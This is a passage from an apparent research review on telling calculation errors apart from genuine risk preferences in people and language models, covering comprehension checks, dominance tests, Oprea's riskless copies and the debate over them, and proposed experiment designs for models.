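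The effect appears in 50% of all conversations, but in only a third of those that pass the comprehension check. The model never misread a lottery. The check mostly removed conversations in which the model chose without calculating, which makes it seem that misunderstanding caused part of the effect.

Discarding failed attempts can also change the mix of lotteries. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, the common ratio effect was largest when the chance of winning was high and almost absent when it was low. If a model mostly failed checks on lotteries with high probabilities, removing those attempts would shrink the average effect even if errors had not influenced any choice. It is safer to compare passed and failed attempts at the same lottery and to report full-sample results too.

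### Dominance tests

Some choices, such as picking a lottery that is first-order stochastically dominated by another on offer, reveal an error without any extra questions. One lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every amount x, its chance of paying at least x is as high or higher, and for some x it is strictly higher. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that adds up each lottery's probabilities from the largest payoff downwards.

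| | Exactly 4,000 | Exactly 3,000 | Nothing | At least 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Lottery B | 10% | 35% | 55% | 45% |

Lottery B has the better chance of paying exactly 3,000, but A has the better chance of paying 4,000 and of paying at least 3,000, so A dominates. The expected utility of A exceeds that of B by

0.10[u(4,000) − u(3,000)] + 0.05[u(3,000) − u(0)].

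Both terms are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a philosophy paper that defends stochastic dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, notes that no widely discussed theory of how people should choose permits dominated options.

Some descriptive theories permit dominance violations. Suppose a chooser has linear utility and applies Echenique and Tserenjigmid's weighting function, with σ at 0.7, to each probability separately. A 20% chance of 100 is then worth 0.256 × 100, or 25.6. Replacing it with a 10% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 99 makes the lottery worse but raises its calculated value to 0.168 × 199, or 33.4. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), economists generally regarded such results as a flaw in the formula, and Kahneman and Tversky added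 an editing stage in which people discard dominated options before weighing the rest. A dominance test with one prize per lottery avoids this complication.

People often fail some dominance tests. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) reports that, in three experiments on dividing money between two assets, an average of 24% to 34% of choices violated dominance. The rate was similar among people whose choices were otherwise perfectly consistent with maximizing some utility function, so a consistency test cannot replace a dominance test.

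Dominance tests usually catch only large errors, which is their main weakness. A model that reads 20% as 22% will still prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 3,000, but the same misreading reverses the square-root chooser's decision in pair 2. Researchers can make the test more sensitive by narrowing the gap between the probabilities, for instance by offering a 21% and a 20% chance of the same prize. Even this version needs no multiplication, so it can't detect calculation errors.

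Passing a test with clearly unequal options is therefore weak evidence about close choices, where the order of the options could still sway Buchanan and Foster's models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5 Nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 0.2% when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, it took the gamble only 14% of the time, showing a caution that was not visible in the unequal choices.

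### Comprehension and risk aversion in people

Bernheim and colleagues tested item-level checks in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The main experiment had 999 participants, who saw each option as a bag of coloured tickets. In the basic lottery task, they chose between a sure amount and a 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% chance of $30. The sure amount was equally often $1 above and $1 below the lottery's expected value, so a risk-neutral person would take it half the time. In the scaled-down version, each option's chance of paying was one fifth of the original, much as pair 2 scales down pair 1.

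Each participant made 20 choices, drawn at random from lottery tasks and their riskless copies. In a riskless copy, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. This amount was shown as a formula unless it was a plain sure amount. For each option, participants filled in a table with the probability of drawing each colour and the payment attached to it. Two thirds of them did this before each choice and could still see the table as they chose. The rest filled in the tables after making all their choices.

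Among people who filled in the lottery tables first, 74% of choices in the basic task were for the sure amount. They chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down version, which is the common ratio effect. Only 11% of the tables contained an error.

| Lottery tables | Sure amount chosen | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Incorrect | 67% | 8 points |

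Risk aversion and the common ratio effect were stronger among people who filled in the lottery tables correctly, whereas they should have been weaker if misunderstanding had caused them. The comparison is imperfect because all the incorrect tables came from half of the participants. Confused people may also choose more randomly, which would pull their choices toward 50%. But neither problem explains why both patterns were so strong when the tables were correct.

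But a correct table doesn't guarantee a correct choice. Riskless copies have a right answer, and people chose the smaller amount 11% of the time. In a quarter of those cases, their tables were correct. Bernheim and colleagues expect the tables to miss even more errors in lotteries, which are harder to evaluate. When people faced the same lottery with each of the two sure amounts, they rejected the larger amount but accepted the smaller one in 6% of cases. Their tables were correct in three quarters of these reversals.

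A rough calculation suggests that undetected errors are a much less plausible explanation for the risk aversion than for the common ratio effect. With a correct table, people chose wrongly in about 3.5% of riskless copies. If errors were equally common in correctly described lotteries, they could explain at most 3.5 of the 25 points by which the sure amount's share exceeded the risk-neutral 50%. Explaining all 25 would take about seven times as many errors. The 15-point common ratio effect would require errors in 7.5% of choices, about twice the riskless rate, although every error would have to be in the direction of the effect.

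### What low confidence means

After each choice, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. If low confidence indicates error, a pattern caused by errors should be weaker among confident choices. The reverse happened among people who filled in the tables last. They took the sure amount in 78% of choices made with confidence of 50 or more, but in only 43% of the others. The common ratio effect was 19 points among the more confident choices and −15 points among the less confident ones. Taken at face value, these results would imply that the mistake was a lack of risk aversion.

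In a second experiment, 600 people rated eight possible reasons for having felt less than fully confident, including misunderstanding the options, using an unreliable shortcut, and being nearly indifferent. For half of the lottery choices, the top reason was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Reasons that suggested a possible mistake were rated highest for 22% of lottery choices, compared with 52% of choices between riskless copies. Other reasons were rated highest for 87% of lottery choices (the percentages add up to more than 100 because of ties). A third experiment, with a more precise question about whether the choice was the person's best decision, gave similar results.

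Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people often report uncertainty about luck instead of doubts about their decision. Enke and Graeber (2026) dispute this in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. They repeated the survey with 206 people and asked a follow-up question to those who blamed their uncertainty on the unknown payoff. In 74% of the answers where that was the top reason, people said that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which option they preferred. In the other 26%, they said only that they didn't know how much money they would get.

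Enke and Graeber also analysed 948 choices between a lottery and a sure amount from an earlier study, where people answered each one five times. People changed their answers more often when the lottery's payoff was more variable, which supports the idea that risk makes the decision itself harder. The follow-up makes it less likely that most people misunderstood the confidence question, but confidence is still an unreliable test for errors. Enke and Graeber agree, since someone may be unsure of their preferences and still choose sensibly given that uncertainty.

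A model's stated confidence would be at least as hard to interpret. If a model takes a 20% chance of 4,000 and reports a confidence of 20, it may be repeating the chance of winning. The probability it gives to its chosen letter is no better as a sign of error, because it can be close to 50% when the model is nearly indifferent. The answer to a narrower question, such as whether the model may have misunderstood an option, is easier to interpret and to compare with its answers to the comprehension questions.

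### Riskless copies and unrecognized certainty

Bernheim and colleagues' third method was to look for the same patterns in riskless copies of the tasks, where risk aversion can't justify choosing the smaller amount. The economist Ryan Oprea had earlier used this method to argue that many apparent risk preferences are errors. The table shows how the patterns changed as the experiments made it clearer that there was no risk. "Sure" means the sure amount in the basic task or the corresponding option in its riskless copy, and "effect" is the common ratio effect in percentage points.

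| Condition | Lotteries: sure, effect | Riskless copies: sure, effect | Wrong choices in riskless copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76%, 17 | 64%, 14 | 24% |
| Tables before each choice | 74%, 15 | 55%, 6 | 11% |
| No tables, reminder that there is no risk | 77%, 14 | 56%, 8 | 20% |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78%, 14 | 60%, 4 | 31% |
| Oprea's format, with reminder | 76%, 10 | 53%, 2 | 27% |

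In the first condition, both patterns also appeared in the riskless copies, which seems to suggest that errors caused them in the lotteries too. When people filled in the tables first or read a reminder, however, the patterns weakened sharply in the riskless copies but remained strong in the lotteries. Comprehension questions can therefore change behaviour as well as measure it, and may do so in only one kind of task.

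The tables help explain why. In 12% of riskless copies, people who first filled in the tables gave answers implying that the payment could vary. In those cases, they chose the "sure" option 71% of the time and showed an effect of 23 points. When they recognized that there was no risk, the figures were 53% and 4 points. Someone who mistakes a riskless copy for a lottery may apply their ordinary risk preferences to it, so a match between the two tasks doesn't show that those preferences are mistakes.

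Part of this contrast is automatic, because people who recognized the absence of risk chose wrongly only 7% of the time, which leaves little room for any pattern. But the type of misunderstanding mattered as well as the number of wrong choices. A fairer comparison is with people who recognized that there was no risk but made some other error in their tables. They chose wrongly about as often as people who saw risk where there was none (33% compared with 35%), yet they chose the "sure" option only 55% of the time and showed an effect of 7 points.

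Some of the remaining pattern may come from people's distrust of their own arithmetic. In a further experiment, 300 people had to calculate the value of each riskless formula. They chose the option their figures favoured 94% of the time when its value was already printed, but only 74% of the time when they had to calculate it. A similar habit in a model would look like a preference for certainty, because a sure amount needs no calculation.

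The order of the tasks also mattered. In the experiment with Oprea's format, people completed lotteries and riskless copies in separate blocks. They chose wrongly in 29% of riskless copies when those came first and in 50% when those came second. In lotteries that came second, the common ratio effect fell below one point. Fatigue or confusion between the tasks may explain these differences. Researchers can prevent such carry-over in models by starting a fresh conversation for each task.

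### Checks in studies of language models

Published lottery experiments on models do not seem to have used item-level comprehension checks. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the model reads two lotteries and is asked for one letter, and Wang and colleagues also asked only for a choice. The closest parallel may be *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), whose experiments on people recorded a rating of their beliefs with each decision. Such a rating shows how someone sees the situation, but not whether they read a stated probability correctly.

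Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, screened whole models by testing whether each of nine switched consistently between a gamble and a range of sure amounts. A model that prefers a sure $6 to a gamble, for example, should also prefer a sure $8. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed, so the researchers fitted prospect theory only to those two. This screen removes very erratic models, but a model that always read 20% as 25% would pass it. Even GPT-4 Turbo sometimes acted against its own stated strategy when the gambles involved losses.

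Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, came closer to separating skills from preferences. They divided economic rationality into 64 skills, wrote multiple-choice questions for 49 of them, and tested 14 models. The questions test arithmetic, probability and expected value separately from choice, and a map shows which simpler skills each advanced skill requires. If a model fails to choose the option with the highest expected utility, a researcher can check whether it can calculate an expected value and pick the larger of two numbers.

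The models almost always did worse on advanced skills than on the simpler skills that those require, so good arithmetic scores are weak evidence that a model will use its arithmetic when choosing between options. Asking for an explanation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for avoiding the certainty effect (an excessive attraction to sure outcomes) from 0.08 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The explanation may have corrected an error or changed how the model ranked the options.

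STEER's scoring doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Where the axioms of expected utility allow more than one answer, Raman and colleagues generally count the risk-neutral one as correct. The square-root chooser would lose a mark for taking the sure 3,000 in pair 1. STEER's "independence" test checks whether adding a third option changes the ranking of the first two, which is different from the independence axiom.

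The skill tests and the choice tests also use different questions, so a model could score 95% on expected value and still miscalculate the lotteries that produce its violations. A researcher could turn STEER's approach into an item-level check by building the skill questions from the numbers in each lottery and asking them many times in fresh conversations. If violations were concentrated in the lotteries that the model often misread or miscalculated, error would be a likely cause. If they were just as common in lotteries that it read and calculated almost perfectly, and whose options were similarly close in value, a preference would be more plausible, though the model might still have failed to apply those skills when it chose.

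## Riskless copies of lotteries

A lottery valuation that differs from the expected value may reflect an error or an attitude to risk. A riskless copy pays that expected value for certain, so valuing it at any other amount can only be an error. If people misvalue the copy in the same way as the lottery, their lottery valuations may be errors too.

### Oprea's hundred boxes

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described every option to participants as a set of 100 boxes. In one task, 10 boxes held $25 and the other 90 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random, which amounts to a 10% chance of $25. Under the copy's rule, the participant received the average of all the boxes:

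(10 × $25 + 90 × $0) / 100 = $2.50.

Oprea measured how much each participant valued a set of boxes with a price list, a table in which every row offers a choice between the same boxes and a sure amount that rises by $1 from row to row. Someone who values the boxes at $2.50 would choose the boxes over $2 but choose $3 over the boxes, and Oprea recorded the midpoint between those two amounts. Participants had a one-in-five chance of being paid according to their choice in a randomly selected row, which gave them a reason to answer every row sincerely.

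The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued 12 sets as lotteries and the same 12 as copies, in two blocks presented in random order. Ten of the sets offered a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of winning or losing $25, and the other two combined a gain with a loss.

People should value the riskless copy of a 10% chance of $25 at $2.50 whatever their attitude to risk, so any other answer is an error.

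### The fourfold pattern

Oprea chose these lotteries to produce the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, in which people seem to like risk when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and to dislike it when gains are likely or losses are unlikely.

The pattern is a standard argument for prospect theory over expected utility, but with a single prize it is not a violation in the lenient sense. A utility function that curves upward for small amounts and downward for large ones would produce the same valuations. The conflict appears when the prize varies. Suppose a chooser values a 90% chance of any prize X at 0.82X and a 10% chance at 0.18X, and set u(0) to zero. Under expected utility, the first valuation means that

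u(0.82X) = 0.9u(X).

Applying this nine times gives u(0.17X) = 0.39u(X), because 0.82⁹ is about 0.17 and 0.9⁹ is about 0.39. The second valuation means that u(0.18X) = 0.1u(X). The smaller amount would then have nearly four times the utility of the larger one, which is impossible for someone who prefers more money. An experiment with one prize, like Oprea's, can show that people depart from expected value in a distinctive way, but showing that no utility function fits requires at least two prizes.

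Oprea found the fourfold pattern in the lotteries, as expected, and also in the copies, where it was 97% as strong on average. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's valuations of the lottery and its copy was zero. People who departed further from expected value in the copies also tended to do so in the lotteries (the correlation was 0.62, counting departures in the direction prospect theory predicts as positive). Only 14% of participants showed the predicted departures in lotteries but not in copies, which is the pattern a pure attitude to risk would produce.

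The two mixed sets tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In one, participants chose between a sure $0 and a set of boxes, half holding a loss of $10 and half holding a gain that rose from row to row. The copy of this set paid half the difference between the gain and the loss, so a gain of $14 meant a certain profit of $2. Many people turned down such certain profits, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the copies as in the lotteries.

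Oprea varied the design to see what drove the errors. Using four boxes instead of 100 made the arithmetic easier but hardly changed the results, so he doubts that difficult sums were the main cause. He suggests that many people avoid the effort of working out how to value the boxes and give a rough answer. Asking for valuations by a different method changed them about four times as much as removing the risk did. University students, who had more training and five times the incentives, showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both tasks. Their pattern was 82% as strong in the riskless copies as in the lotteries.

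He concludes that valuations of this kind reveal the shortcuts people take with complicated options more than their tastes for risk. He does not deny that risk preferences exist, and he expects the match between lotteries and copies to break down in some settings. If participants were told the expected value, for example, valuing the copy would become trivial, but they would still have to decide how they felt about the lottery's risk.

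### The objection from confusion

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment had confused participants. Simonsohn set out the argument on the research blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about an example lottery and four about its copy. Each question had only three possible answers, but 75% of participants got at least one wrong.

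Confusion also showed in the valuations. Some participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, which violates dominance. Banki and colleagues found that 21% of Oprea's participants made an error of this kind, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who answered every comprehension question correctly, the rate was 12.4%, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

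The most damaging result is that the quarter of participants who made no comprehension errors had median valuations at expected value for the copies but median valuations that followed the fourfold pattern for the lotteries. The people who best understood the task appeared to treat risk differently from certainty, as prospect theory predicts.

Data Colada gives two reasons why confused people might misvalue copies in the same direction as lotteries. Some may have believed that the copies were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers tend toward the middle of the price list, which alone produces what looks like the fourfold pattern. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, since a person who answers one block at random is likely to do the same in the other.

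A worked example shows how much a careless minority can do. Suppose 60% of participants answer attentively and have a real taste for long shots, so that they value a 10% chance of $25 at $4.50 and its copy at the correct $2.50. The remaining 40% answer both at random, with an average of $12.50. The mean valuations are then

lottery: 0.6 × 4.50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = $7.70

copy: 0.6 × 2.50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = $6.50.

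The mean valuation of the lottery is $5.20 above expected value and that of the copy is $4.00 above it, so the pattern looks 77% as strong in the copy, even though every attentive participant has a real preference and makes no mistakes. Subtracting the copy's mean from the lottery's removes the shared error, but the difference is only $1.20. Attentive participants are willing to pay $2.00 for the risk, but the careless ones bring down the average.

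### Means, medians and what people learned in training

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the apparent reversal depends on using medians. When he kept only the participants with no comprehension errors but used means, as in his original analysis, the fourfold pattern and loss aversion remained in the copies and were highly significant in every task. The correlation between lotteries and copies also stayed about as strong.

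Both calculations can be right. If 100 people value the copy worth $2.50, and 60 answer $2.50, 30 answer $8.50 and 10 answer $0.50, the median is $2.50 because most of them value the copy correctly, and the mean is $4.10 because three quarters of the errors are too high. Oprea likewise found that about three quarters of the departures from expected value were in the direction of prospect theory, in copies and lotteries alike. He wanted to learn what form people's errors take, and for that purpose the direction of the errors matters more than how many people avoid them. But the median matters more for deciding whether mistakes explain how a typical person who understands the task values lotteries.

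Oprea's other reply is that the comprehension questions were meant to teach, not to measure. They used an example with 50 boxes containing $16 and 50 containing nothing. Participants had to give the chance of receiving $16, then $8, then $4, then $0, and could move on only after choosing the right answer.

| Amount received | Correct answer for the lottery | Correct answer for the copy |
|---|---|---|
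| $16 | 50% | 0% |
| $8 | 0% | 100% |
| $4 | 0% | 0% |
| $0 | 50% | 0% |

Someone who mistakes the copy for a lottery would answer 50% to the first and last questions. Error rates on the copy fell by more than half across the questions, and by the last one they were slightly below the rate for the $4 question, which doesn't test this confusion. Only 12% of training errors both came on the last question and fitted the belief that the copy was a lottery. When Oprea excluded participants by narrower criteria of this sort instead of for any error, even the median valuation of the copies followed prospect theory.

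The falling error rate is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Once a participant has learned that $8 is certain, the last two answers follow by elimination, and someone who clicked 0% throughout would get three of the four questions right. Oprea's student sample offers better evidence, because those participants answered twelve further questions and their error rates stayed low.

He also points out that participants who made more training errors showed a stronger fourfold pattern in both lotteries and copies. If those errors came mainly from mistaking copies for lotteries, the pattern should have been stronger only in the copies, whereas a general lack of effort would strengthen it in both. The pattern also appeared in the copies among participants who had not yet seen the lotteries and so had less reason to expect risk.

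The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both accept that careless or approximate answers can produce the fourfold pattern. Banki and colleagues regard such answers as measurement error, while Oprea says the copies were designed to detect them. They still disagree about how common these answers were in the decades of earlier experiments that support prospect theory. The high rate of dominance violations in Oprea's data counts against generalizing from it to those experiments. He postponed a full answer, but cites a study by the economist Ferdinand Vieider that found similar results with few dominance violations. The later evidence favours the critics on confusion about the payment rule, since Bernheim and colleagues found that the shared pattern weakens when people recognize that there is no risk.

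### Choosing instead of valuing

If answers drift toward the middle of a price list, researchers can replace the list with a choice between two options, such as $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, which has no middle. Someone who answers at random takes each option half the time, whatever the probability, so random answers cannot create a difference between likely and unlikely gains.

Wu ran a binary-choice experiment of this kind with lotteries and copies. According to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but showed no such difference when the options were copies. The result only partly supported prospect theory, because only about half the participants took the 10% lottery, as would happen if they chose at random. The difference between likely and unlikely gains is more informative, because neither random choice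 nor an error that people make equally in lotteries and copies can explain it.

The evidence from choices is mixed, however. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which binary choices between copies were nearly identical to those between lotteries. The two experiments used different instructions and tasks, and the title of Wu's paper, *There is No Smoke with Mirrors when Instructions are Clear*, indicates that he considers the instructions the important difference. If he is right, the shared pattern depends on how well an experiment explains its payment rule.

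### Wakker's objection to the inference

Even a perfect match between lotteries and copies might not support Oprea's conclusion. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless options can produce the same irrational patterns as lotteries but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky called the theory's departures from expected utility normatively unacceptable, so they never presented these departures as rational tastes. They also based the theory on general principles of perception, such as sensitivity to changes instead of absolute levels, which apply to riskless judgments too. On this view, finding the pattern in copies supports the theory.

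The dispute is partly about what "preference" means. Oprea reserves the word for a ranking that should count when judging a person's welfare, whereas economists more often use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal. Wakker argues that, in the more common sense, a risk preference is still a risk preference even if it shares features with preferences about riskless things, just as humans are still human even though they share most of their genes with other apes. Complexity may explain why people weight probabilities as they do, but the weighting would still describe their choices.

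Errors still need to be separated from preferences despite this objection, because a pattern that comes entirely from shortcuts would disappear if the chooser made no mistakes, however well a weighting function predicts it. But the objection does limit what a researcher can conclude from finding an error. A researcher who only wants to forecast choices can keep the weighting function, while one who wants to know what the chooser would do without the errors has to remove it. Wakker notes that economists have used prospect theory for the second purpose, by estimating the distortions and then correcting for them.

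### The experiment on language models

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, raised the stakes to $50 and repeated Oprea's comparison with five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a DeepSeek model. Each model valued sets of 100 boxes as lotteries and as riskless copies, with gains and with losses. The lotteries used 19 evenly spaced probabilities from 5% to 95%.

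They also varied the models' supposed ability. Some prompts told the model that it was "very bad at math", others that it was average at it, and others that it was a mathematical genius. A baseline prompt gave no such description. The researchers ran every combination ten times, which made

4 prompts × 2 payment rules × 2 (gains or losses) × 19 probabilities × 5 models × 10 runs = 15,200 observations.

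If the fourfold pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing the boxes, models should value lotteries and their riskless copies similarly, and the pattern should grow stronger when models are told they are worse at math. Both predictions held. Valuations of lotteries and copies generally moved together, and no model ever showed the pattern in lotteries but not in copies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3 departed markedly from expected value. The three stronger models mostly gave the expected value, but they showed the fourfold pattern most clearly when told that they were very bad at math.

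Horton and colleagues think random noise is an implausible explanation, because it should sometimes have produced the opposite pattern and never did. They doubt that the models had memorized Oprea's results, which were recent and used fewer probabilities and a different prize. They also don't think the models were simply giving standard answers to familiar lottery questions, since the answers varied with the supposed ability. In their view, the models had most likely learned from human writing how people respond to complicated decisions. They add that only data from people can settle the dispute between Oprea and his critics.

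### How far the model results go

The consistency that Horton and colleagues observed doesn't rule out noise in the form of random answers spread over the whole scale. Such answers pull the averages toward the middle of the scale, which produces the fourfold pattern every time. A model that often defaulted to $25 would produce the same pattern without any randomness.

The results for the stronger models have a different weakness. Without an instruction to be bad at math, these models mostly valued the lotteries at expected value, so there was no departure for the copies to explain. The instruction created the departures, and a model that follows it may not be making an error. It could work out that a 90% chance of $50 is worth $45, then answer $38 because that seems like what a person with poor arithmetic would say. A model that imitated this stereotype of human error well would presumably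 show the same pattern for lotteries and copies.

It is also unclear whether the models treated the copies as riskless. Horton and colleagues report no check of this, and the valuations can't replace one, because $45 is both the correct answer for the copy and the answer a risk-neutral model would give if it treated the copy as a lottery. Matching valuations in the two tasks are therefore least informative for the models that calculate best.

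GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3 provide better evidence of shared errors, because they seem to have departed from expected value even without the instruction. But they may have treated both tasks as lotteries, and both are far behind current models. The reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, such as GPT-5.1, chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximizer would when the prompt stated the probabilities, so repeating the experiment on similar models might reveal no departures to explain.

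These limits partly reflect the study's purpose. Horton and colleagues use models as stand-ins for people and say that the models' own behaviour is not their focus. A model that convincingly imitates someone who is bad at math can be useful for that. But a researcher diagnosing a model's own violations would need to know whether the model made a mistake itself or was imitating a person who makes them.

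### A better test for models

To test models themselves, a researcher could start with those that depart from expected value when the prompt assigns them no character. GPT-4.1 is a candidate, because Mikaelson and colleagues found that it valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at only 7.57 tokens. The researcher would describe this lottery as 100 boxes, 50 of which hold 20 tokens, and write a riskless copy, worth exactly 10 tokens, that differs only in the sentence about payment.

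The sure amount should appear as 100 boxes with identical contents, as it did in Oprea's price lists. Otherwise, a model that favours the shorter or simpler option would appear to prefer certainty. Presenting each choice in a fresh conversation would be better than using a full price list, and the order of the options should be reversed half the time. The sure amounts should not be centred on 10 tokens, the copy's correct value, because a model that answered at random would then appear to value the copy correctly. If the amounts ran from 2 to 12, that model would appear to value it at about 7, and the researcher would see the error.

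After each choice, the researcher would copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy whether the payment from the boxes could vary, and what it could be. In a separate version, the prompt would include a plain statement that the riskless option involves no chance, like the reminders Bernheim and colleagues gave people. Different combinations of valuations and answers would suggest different explanations.

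| Value of lottery | Value of copy | Does the model say the copy's payment is fixed? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7.6 | About 10 | Yes | Dislike of risk, or an error that occurs only with risk |
| About 7.6 | About 7.6 | Yes | An error common to both tasks |
| About 7.6 | About 7.6 | No | Unclear, because the model may have taken the copy for a lottery |
| About 10 | About 10 | Yes or no | No departure from expected value to explain |

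To compare lotteries with different stakes, the researcher could divide the risk premium by the spread of the bet, as Mikaelson and colleagues do. Dividing the riskless copy's shortfall by the same spread would show how much of the premium reappears when there is no risk.

Ordinary risk aversion does not violate expected utility, so the test should also include the two pairs that reveal the common ratio effect. In the copy of pair 1, the set with 80 boxes holding 4,000 pays an average of 3,200, and the other set pays 3,000. In the copy of pair 2, the set with the 4,000 boxes again pays more, an average of 800 against 750. A model that takes the 3,000 option in the first copy and the 4,000 option in the second shows a common ratio effect that no attitude to risk can explain. Four hundred answers to each question would give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points for each share and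 about 3.5 points for the difference between two shares, enough to reliably detect a 10-point difference.

The researcher could make the task harder instead of telling the model that it is bad at math. For example, 37 boxes holding $23.40 are harder to average than 50 boxes holding $20, although the rule is the same. If harder numbers moved the valuations of lotteries and their copies in the same direction by similar amounts, that would be evidence of a real error. The "very bad at math" prompt could stay as a comparison, followed by a question asking for the exact average. A model that gave the right average after a wrong valuation was probably pretending to be bad at math.

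The top row of the table would remain ambiguous even in this design. Oprea cites experiments by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which people bid too much for an object of uncertain value. The error was 20 percentage points less common when the object paid its average value for certain, which suggests that uncertainty itself can make a problem harder. A model could likewise value every copy correctly and still make mistakes with lotteries, so valuing a copy correctly does not prove that its caution about the lottery is a preference.

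## Letting the model calculate, or calculating for it

A riskless copy of a choice removes the risk but keeps the arithmetic. Researchers can also keep the risk and help with the arithmetic, either by letting the model calculate before it answers or by giving the expected value in the prompt. This help should eliminate patterns caused by multiplication errors but leave those caused by the model's attitude to risk.

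### Removing the arithmetic

Without help, a risk-neutral chooser whose products are typically off by about 5% wrongly takes the 3,000 lottery in pair 2 about 18% of the time. If the prompt gives the expected values, 750 and 800, this chooser always takes the 4,000 lottery. The square-root chooser, who makes no mistakes, still takes the 3,000 lottery because its expected utility is higher.

Written reasoning and a printed expected value remove different errors. A model that reasons in writing may notice that it misread a probability, but it may also write down a wrong product. A printed expected value is always right, but only a risk-neutral chooser can decide from it alone. The square-root chooser still has to calculate 13.7 and 12.6 to compare them, and could get those figures wrong.

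In *Displaying expected values in risk elicitation tasks*, Hermann and Musshoff (2019) gave 208 students one of two standard tests of risk attitudes and showed some of them the expected values of the options. Seeing these values had no significant effect on the measured attitudes, even among the less numerate students. This suggests that the attitudes did not come from mistakes in multiplication, although a sample of that size, divided between two tests and two conditions, could miss a modest effect.

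### One gamble under many conditions

Mikaelson and colleagues let models calculate in one experiment and printed the expected value in another. In the first, their stability test, the options were the 50% chance of 20 tokens and sure amounts from 5 to 15. They asked about each of the eleven amounts 50 times, then fitted a curve to the share of answers that took the sure amount x:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

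The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −β₀/β₁.

The researchers ran this test on fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. In some prompts they asked the model to explain its thinking before answering, and in others they asked for the answer alone. The models' built-in reasoning was off, so any written calculation had to appear in the reply. They also varied the option order, the answer format, and whether the eleven amounts appeared together or in separate conversations.

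The earlier generations came closer to risk neutrality when they explained their thinking, and also when they saw all the amounts together. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Among the smallest models, it fell from 8.97 in the first generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4 nano, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutrality.

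Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models calculate the expected value whenever the format makes it easy. The effect of explaining supports this better than the effect of layout does, because a model that sees the whole list could also look risk neutral if it were biased towards the list's midpoint.

### Why 9.5 tokens counts as neutral

A risk-neutral model's measured certainty equivalent is about 9.5 tokens rather than 10, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens. At exactly 10, the model has no reason to prefer either option, so the measurement depends on how it breaks the tie.

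| Choice when the sure amount is 10 | Measured certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| Always the sure amount | 9.5 |
| Each option half the time | 10 |
| Always the gamble | 10.5 |

Other experiments suggest that models usually choose the safer option when expected values are tied. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 chose between a sure gain and two gambles with the same expected value. Both took the sure gain every time, and o3 described this in its written reasoning as a natural tie-breaker. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 28% of ties and Gemini 3 Flash in 26%, but GPT-4o mini took it in 57%.

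This half-token gap affects how to read the other results. Mikaelson and colleagues call GPT-4.1 mini risk seeking because its certainty equivalent was 10.02, but a risk-neutral model that broke ties at random would get almost the same figure. A later experiment used plain dollar gambles and a scale from 0, the gamble's lowest payoff, to 1, its highest. They describe models that scored between 0.41 and 0.48 as mildly risk averse. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.475, which is equivalent to 9.5 tokens on a range from 0 to 20.

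The whole-token steps also hide small amounts of risk aversion. A chooser with the utility function u(x) = x^0.9 values the gamble at 9.26 tokens, so they would prefer the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but take a sure 10 over the gamble. A risk-neutral model that breaks ties towards safety would make the same choices, so both would score 9.5.

### Rewording the gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues tested four newer models on a wider set of changes, with each developer's default reasoning setting. The set included 37 versions of the prompt that kept its information the same and 31 that differed by at most one added sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday." Five wordings concerned the probabilities:

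- "50% chance of receiving 20 Tokens, 50% chance of receiving 0 Tokens"
- "50% chance of receiving 20 Tokens, otherwise 0 Tokens"
- the first wording with 0.50 in place of 50%
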